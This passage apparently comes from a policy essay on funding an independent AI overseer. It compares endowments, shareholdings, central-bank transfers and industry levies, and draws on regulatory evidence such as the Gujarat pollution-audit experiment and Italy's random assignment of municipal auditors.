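Charging chip makers instead of developers would be simpler, but Nvidia sells so many of the chips that it might supply most of the overseer's income. Nvidia also gains when developers train more and larger models, so it wouldn't be a neutral payer. But it would have less reason than a developer to care about the overseer's decision on any one model.

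#### An endowment

One large advantage of an endowment over a levy is that a company can't threaten to withhold money it has already paid. If six developers contributed equally, each would pay about $2.1 billion once. After that, their conduct and financial results would not directly affect the overseer's budget, provided the endowment didn't invest in their shares.

The size of the endowment is hard to set in advance. At a return of 2%, the overseer would need $25 billion to spend $500 million a year, twice as much as at 4%. It would need more if its spending had to keep up with inflation without drawing down the original fund. Low returns forced the Bank of England to give up a similar arrangement. If AI oversight turned out to need $1 billion a year, somebody would have to pay into the endowment again, and the bargaining over money would restart.

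A fund of $12.5 billion would also tempt politicians, as the Fed's surplus did. An endowment suits a small research or auditing body better than a large regulator, because a small body needs a smaller fund and has more predictable costs.

#### Shares in AI companies

Governments could buy or receive shares in AI companies and use the income for oversight. Britain has set up a sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to build the country's own strengths in AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Even if the unit invested the full £500 million in shares paying a 2% dividend, it would receive only £10 million a year. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividend, so the government might have to sell shares to raise any money.

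This source of income would give the overseer a direct stake in the success of the firms it supervises. If it owned $25 billion of their shares and blocking a release lowered their value by 10%, it would lose $2.5 billion, five times its yearly budget. It would therefore have a much stronger reason to care about its profits than the central banks that Goncharov and colleagues studied had.

Companies could also retaliate legally by withholding dividends, since their boards decide whether to pay them. Moving the shares to the finance ministry would remove the overseer's financial stake in its own decisions, but the dividends would then belong to the ministry, and the overseer would have to ask politicians for the money. Public shareholdings seem the worst of the four funding sources for an overseer, though they may have merits as a way to share AI profits with the public.

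#### Money from the central bank

A transfer from the Fed would come closest to real seigniorage. A payment of $500 million would add less than 5% to the Fed's yearly running costs. The developers would have no part in the payment, so their profits, mergers and computing use wouldn't affect it. The transfer would probably be lawful under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision.

Congress could avoid a dispute like the consumer bureau's by ordering the Fed to pay a fixed amount on a fixed date, whether or not the Fed had made a profit. That amount would not grow with the industry, so Congress would have to link it to a measure such as inflation or the developers' revenue.

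Taxpayers would bear the cost of a transfer, which is hard to justify when six companies create most of the work and can easily afford to pay for it. Congress could replace the public's money by taxing the developers separately and sending the proceeds to the Treasury. The overseer's budget still wouldn't depend on how much any developer paid.

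## Rules that separate paying from influencing

A levy on AI developers could protect their overseer's independence almost as well as a fixed transfer from the Fed, if the law stopped both developers and politicians from changing the amount at short notice. People who take this mixed position think the source of an overseer's money matters less than who can change the amount.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, advises regulators of energy, water, transport and communications on funding. Its report *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) calls the source of funding "less important" than how governments determine a regulator's needs, grant the money and control its spending. Another OECD report, *Equipping Agile and Autonomous Regulators*, makes the slightly more cautious claim that these arrangements matter "at least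 as much" as the source of funding.

Latvia's utilities regulator is an example of what the OECD has in mind. It charged fees to the firms it supervised, but the cabinet set the rate, and some ministries had controlling stakes in those firms. During the global financial crisis the cabinet cut the rate from 0.2% to 0.17%. That alone would reduce the regulator's income by 15%, and if the firms' business also shrank by a tenth, the total loss would be almost a quarter. The ministers may only have wanted to help struggling companies, but fee funding didn't protect the regulator from their decision. Since 2017 the fee has been written into the law itself.

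The OECD's survey evidence is weaker than this example. Fifty-seven regulators in 31 countries answered questions about their resources in 2021. Among those funded by a mix of fees and public money, 41% said they had lacked enough money at some point in the previous five years, a higher share than among regulators with a single source. But the regulators were judging their own budgets during a pandemic, and the OECD doesn't claim that mixed funding caused the shortages. The survey also can't show that control over funding matters more than its source. To test that, researchers would have to compare similar regulators that had the same source of money but different rules about who could change their funding.

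Some regulators put more weight on the source of funding. The ECRB, a board of energy regulators from countries such as Ukraine, considers its members more independent when they have their own budgets, funded mainly by fees. But it is describing budgets that the law guarantees, so its view is compatible with the OECD's.

### The Gujarat audit experiment

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides better evidence that payment rules can change what inspectors report. Since 1996 the state has required plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire an outside auditor, who visits three times a year and reports to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The plants chose the auditors and paid them an average of about 24,000 rupees. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

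Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system for two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random half of them, 233 plants, moved to new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
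- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the rest earned 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also rechecked some plants under the old rules. They found that 59% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but the auditors had reported only 7% above it. Many auditors seem to have invented results that would pass without looking suspiciously clean:

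| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Auditors' reports | Independent rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old rules | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new rules | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

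About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. J-PAL, the research network that the four economists belong to, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The board rarely cut off a plant's electricity or ordered it to close for slightly exceeding a limit, but it usually did so when a reading was more than ten times the limit. Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour only where plants expected a serious penalty. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues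 limited the influence of such readings, the estimate shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the readings were real.

The researchers tested the four measures as a package, so nobody knows what pooled payment would have achieved alone. The sample was too small to test each measure separately, and some would probably fail without the others. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would get more work even at a flat fee. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't assign it at random.

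The experiment also didn't test a levy. The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the plants had no reason to lobby over its size. In 2015 the board began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, and made the plants pay a fixed price.

### An Italian reform that left pay alone

A reform in Italy comes closer to showing whether it matters who chooses an auditor or who pays. Italian towns must have an outside auditor for their budgets, and until 2011 the mayor in effect chose the auditor. The national government then replaced the mayor's choice with a random draw from a public list. The towns kept paying their auditors under the same national pay rules.

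Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied 5,603 towns that switched to randomly chosen auditors at different times, as their old auditors' three-year terms ended. With the new auditors, towns spent 9% more on repaying debt and their budget surpluses rose by 8%, mainly because they collected more property tax.

Under the old system, 57% of auditors got a second term. The reform improved budgets more in towns whose last auditor had been in a first term and could still hope for another, as the formula for leniency predicts. So letting an inspected body pay its inspector may do little harm, provided the body can't choose the inspector or vary the pay. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the reform also brought in many new auditors.

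The reform worked better where the auditors had more expertise, though, and Vannutelli sees a possible trade-off between an auditor's independence and knowledge of the town. The problem could be worse for AI developers that must hire outside auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but a draw for AI audits might include only a handful of qualified firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

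The reform also proved easy to weaken. In 2019 Italy's large towns regained, through negotiation, the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

### Seven rules and what they cost

A country usually has only one overseer for an industry, so it can't assign overseers by lottery. Seven rules would still make it harder for anyone to change the overseer's income in response to a particular decision, though each has a drawback.

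Writing the funding formula into statute protects an overseer from ministers who would otherwise set its income each year. Latvia's cabinet could once lower the fee by itself, but now lowering it would require changing the law. However, a formula goes out of date. If the industry becomes riskier without growing, the overseer gets more work but no more money. If the industry booms, the overseer may receive more than it can use.

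Automatic collection deals with payers who withhold money and with agency heads who, like Vought, don't ask for it. The law sets a date, and the bills go out without anyone's permission. In Albania, for example, taking a utility to court for unpaid fees is slow, so the water regulator first meets the utility's managers to agree on terms of payment. That is practical, but the regulator has to bargain over its own income with a firm it supervises.

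Belgium avoids this by having the finance ministry collect a duty on electricity and gas and pay the energy regulator from it. Firms can't easily withhold the money, but the regulator receives it only up to a budget that parliament approves. Wherever a ministry handles the money, the law also has to stop the ministry from keeping some. In the OECD's 2021 survey, 38% of fee-funded regulators said their fees could go to other purposes, usually the central government's budget. With automatic collection, though, firms must keep paying even if the overseer does little with the money.

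A reserve lets an overseer keep operating when its income falls or an unexpected cost arises. An overseer that spends $100 million a year and has $25 million saved could operate for three months with no income, or for two and a half years with 10% less than it needs. Ireland's utilities regulator sets aside a contingency fund each year, partly for legal challenges. Without such a fund, a large payer might use those challenges to drain the regulator's budget.

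Politicians could take a large reserve, or a hostile head could use it as a reason to refuse new money. Latvia limits the first risk by lowering bills to return any savings above 25% of yearly fee income. A law could limit the second by requiring collection to continue until the reserve reaches its maximum.

Capping each firm's share of the budget reduces the damage one firm can do by leaving, but it makes smaller firms pay more. Suppose four firms would pay $40 million, $30 million, $20 million and $10 million in proportion to their revenue, and the law limits each to 30% of the $100 million total. The largest firm saves $10 million, and the two smallest each pay a third more. If one firm then closes, the other three can pay at most $90 million, so the overseer must cover the rest from its reserve or public money. The cap seems worthwhile only if the largest firm could realistically leave.

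Under the fifth rule, a body that includes no payers approves the budget. The OECD advises against letting a regulator set its own fees without outside scrutiny, and this body could provide that scrutiny without giving firms a vote. When the OECD surveyed Canada's energy regulator in 2015, the regulator discussed its spending plans with a committee that included the companies it regulated. Such companies may know where a regulator wastes money, so excluding them loses some useful information, but they could comment in public instead.

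The body that approves the budget also gives the government a new way to interfere, through the appointment of its members. One remedy is to divide the appointments. The French telecoms regulator had seven board members in 2015, of whom the president of the republic appointed three and the heads of the two parliamentary chambers appointed two each. A budget body chosen this way would be harder for one politician to control, but might reach decisions more slowly.

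Public audit makes waste easier to find, which matters more when nobody votes on the budget. Ireland's state auditor examines the utilities regulator's accounts and reports to a parliamentary committee, although the regulator needs no one's approval for its budget. But financial accounts don't show whether inspectors were lenient. To check that, an overseer could use Gujarat's method of having outsiders repeat a random sample of inspections. This would be expensive where few outsiders have the skills, and the overseer would have to share firms' secrets with them.

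The last rule is a legislative review every few years, so that elected politicians can correct an outdated formula or a failing overseer. In the 2021 survey, 90% of regulators had their budgets decided yearly and the rest had at least three years between decisions. A longer interval gives opponents fewer chances to punish a decision if the budget is binding throughout. Peru approves three-year budgets for its regulators, but only the first year is binding. The law should also say what happens if the legislature misses its deadline. The FDA's drug fees end unless Congress renews them, which gives the industry leverage at each renewal. If the old formula stayed in force until a new law replaced it, the overseer wouldn't face that deadline, but legislators would have less reason to finish the review on time.

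### Four schemes under pressure

The table rates four schemes against a government that wants a weaker overseer, against the largest payer wanting the same, and against the two working together. It assumes that the government appoints the overseer's head and can block a new law but can't pass one. The formula levy includes automatic collection and a reserve equal to a quarter of yearly spending. The ratings are judgments based on the cases in earlier sections.

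| Scheme | Hostile government | Hostile largest payer | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriation | Weak: it can block the money | Fair: the firm has no fee to withhold but can lobby every year | Very weak: the firm lobbies for a cut and the government holds up the budget |
| Levy set by the overseer | Fair: the money needs no vote, but a new head can lower the levy | Fair if the firm must pay, weak if it can leave or has a seat on the board | Weak: the new head cuts the levy and the firm welcomes it |
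| Levy released by the legislature | Weak: it can block permission to spend | Weak: the firm can lobby every year, and a cut lowers its own bill | Very weak: both gain from a cut that saves taxpayers nothing |
| Formula levy with a reserve | Fairly strong: the income continues, but a new head can leave it unspent | Fairly strong: the firm can't vary the levy, and the reserve covers a temporary loss | Fair: the income survives, but the head may not use it |

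A levy that the legislature must release each year does worst at separating paying from influencing, even though it is meant to combine industry money with democratic control. A few companies can pay most of it, as with any other levy, and the budget is as easy to block as any yearly appropriation. OFHEO had both problems. An appropriation from general taxes at least gives other legislators a reason to ask why a cut would help one company.

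The reserve gives only temporary protection against a large payer. If a firm that supplies a quarter of the income leaves, the reserve replaces its payments for one year. After that, the overseer has to shrink unless the law lets it charge the remaining firms a third more. An overseer that sets its own levy can raise the rate immediately, so this power is better than a fixed formula when the overseer's head wants to keep it strong.

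None of the funding schemes works well if the government controls the head of the oversight body, so protecting the head from dismissal would help more than refining the funding formula further. If the government also has the votes to pass a law, it can abolish the formula, much as Congress lowered the limit on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding in 2025.

### When the protected overseer is a bad one

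A budget that only a new law can cut also protects an overseer that is lazy, wasteful or unreasonably harsh. The Fed's building project suggests that public reports and hearings don't always keep spending under control.

But cutting the budget is often a poor way to improve an overseer. A lazy agency with less money will probably carry out fewer inspections. A harsh one may drop its routine work and keep pursuing the cases its critics dislike. Courts can overturn an unlawful decision, and the legislature can narrow an agency's powers without reducing the number of inspectors. A fixed term limits how long a bad leader can stay in charge. In the OECD's 2015 survey, 41 of 48 regulators had board members with fixed terms and clear rules for removing them.

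These remedies are slower than refusing the money, and they may not be enough if the law makes both the head and the budget hard to change. A compromise would let the legislature cut the budget by a simple yearly vote, but by no more than 10% a year. A determined majority could then cut the overseer's budget by 27% in three years. It couldn't close the overseer after one unpopular decision, and voters would often have a say before the cuts went deep. The limit would also slow cuts that the overseer deserved.
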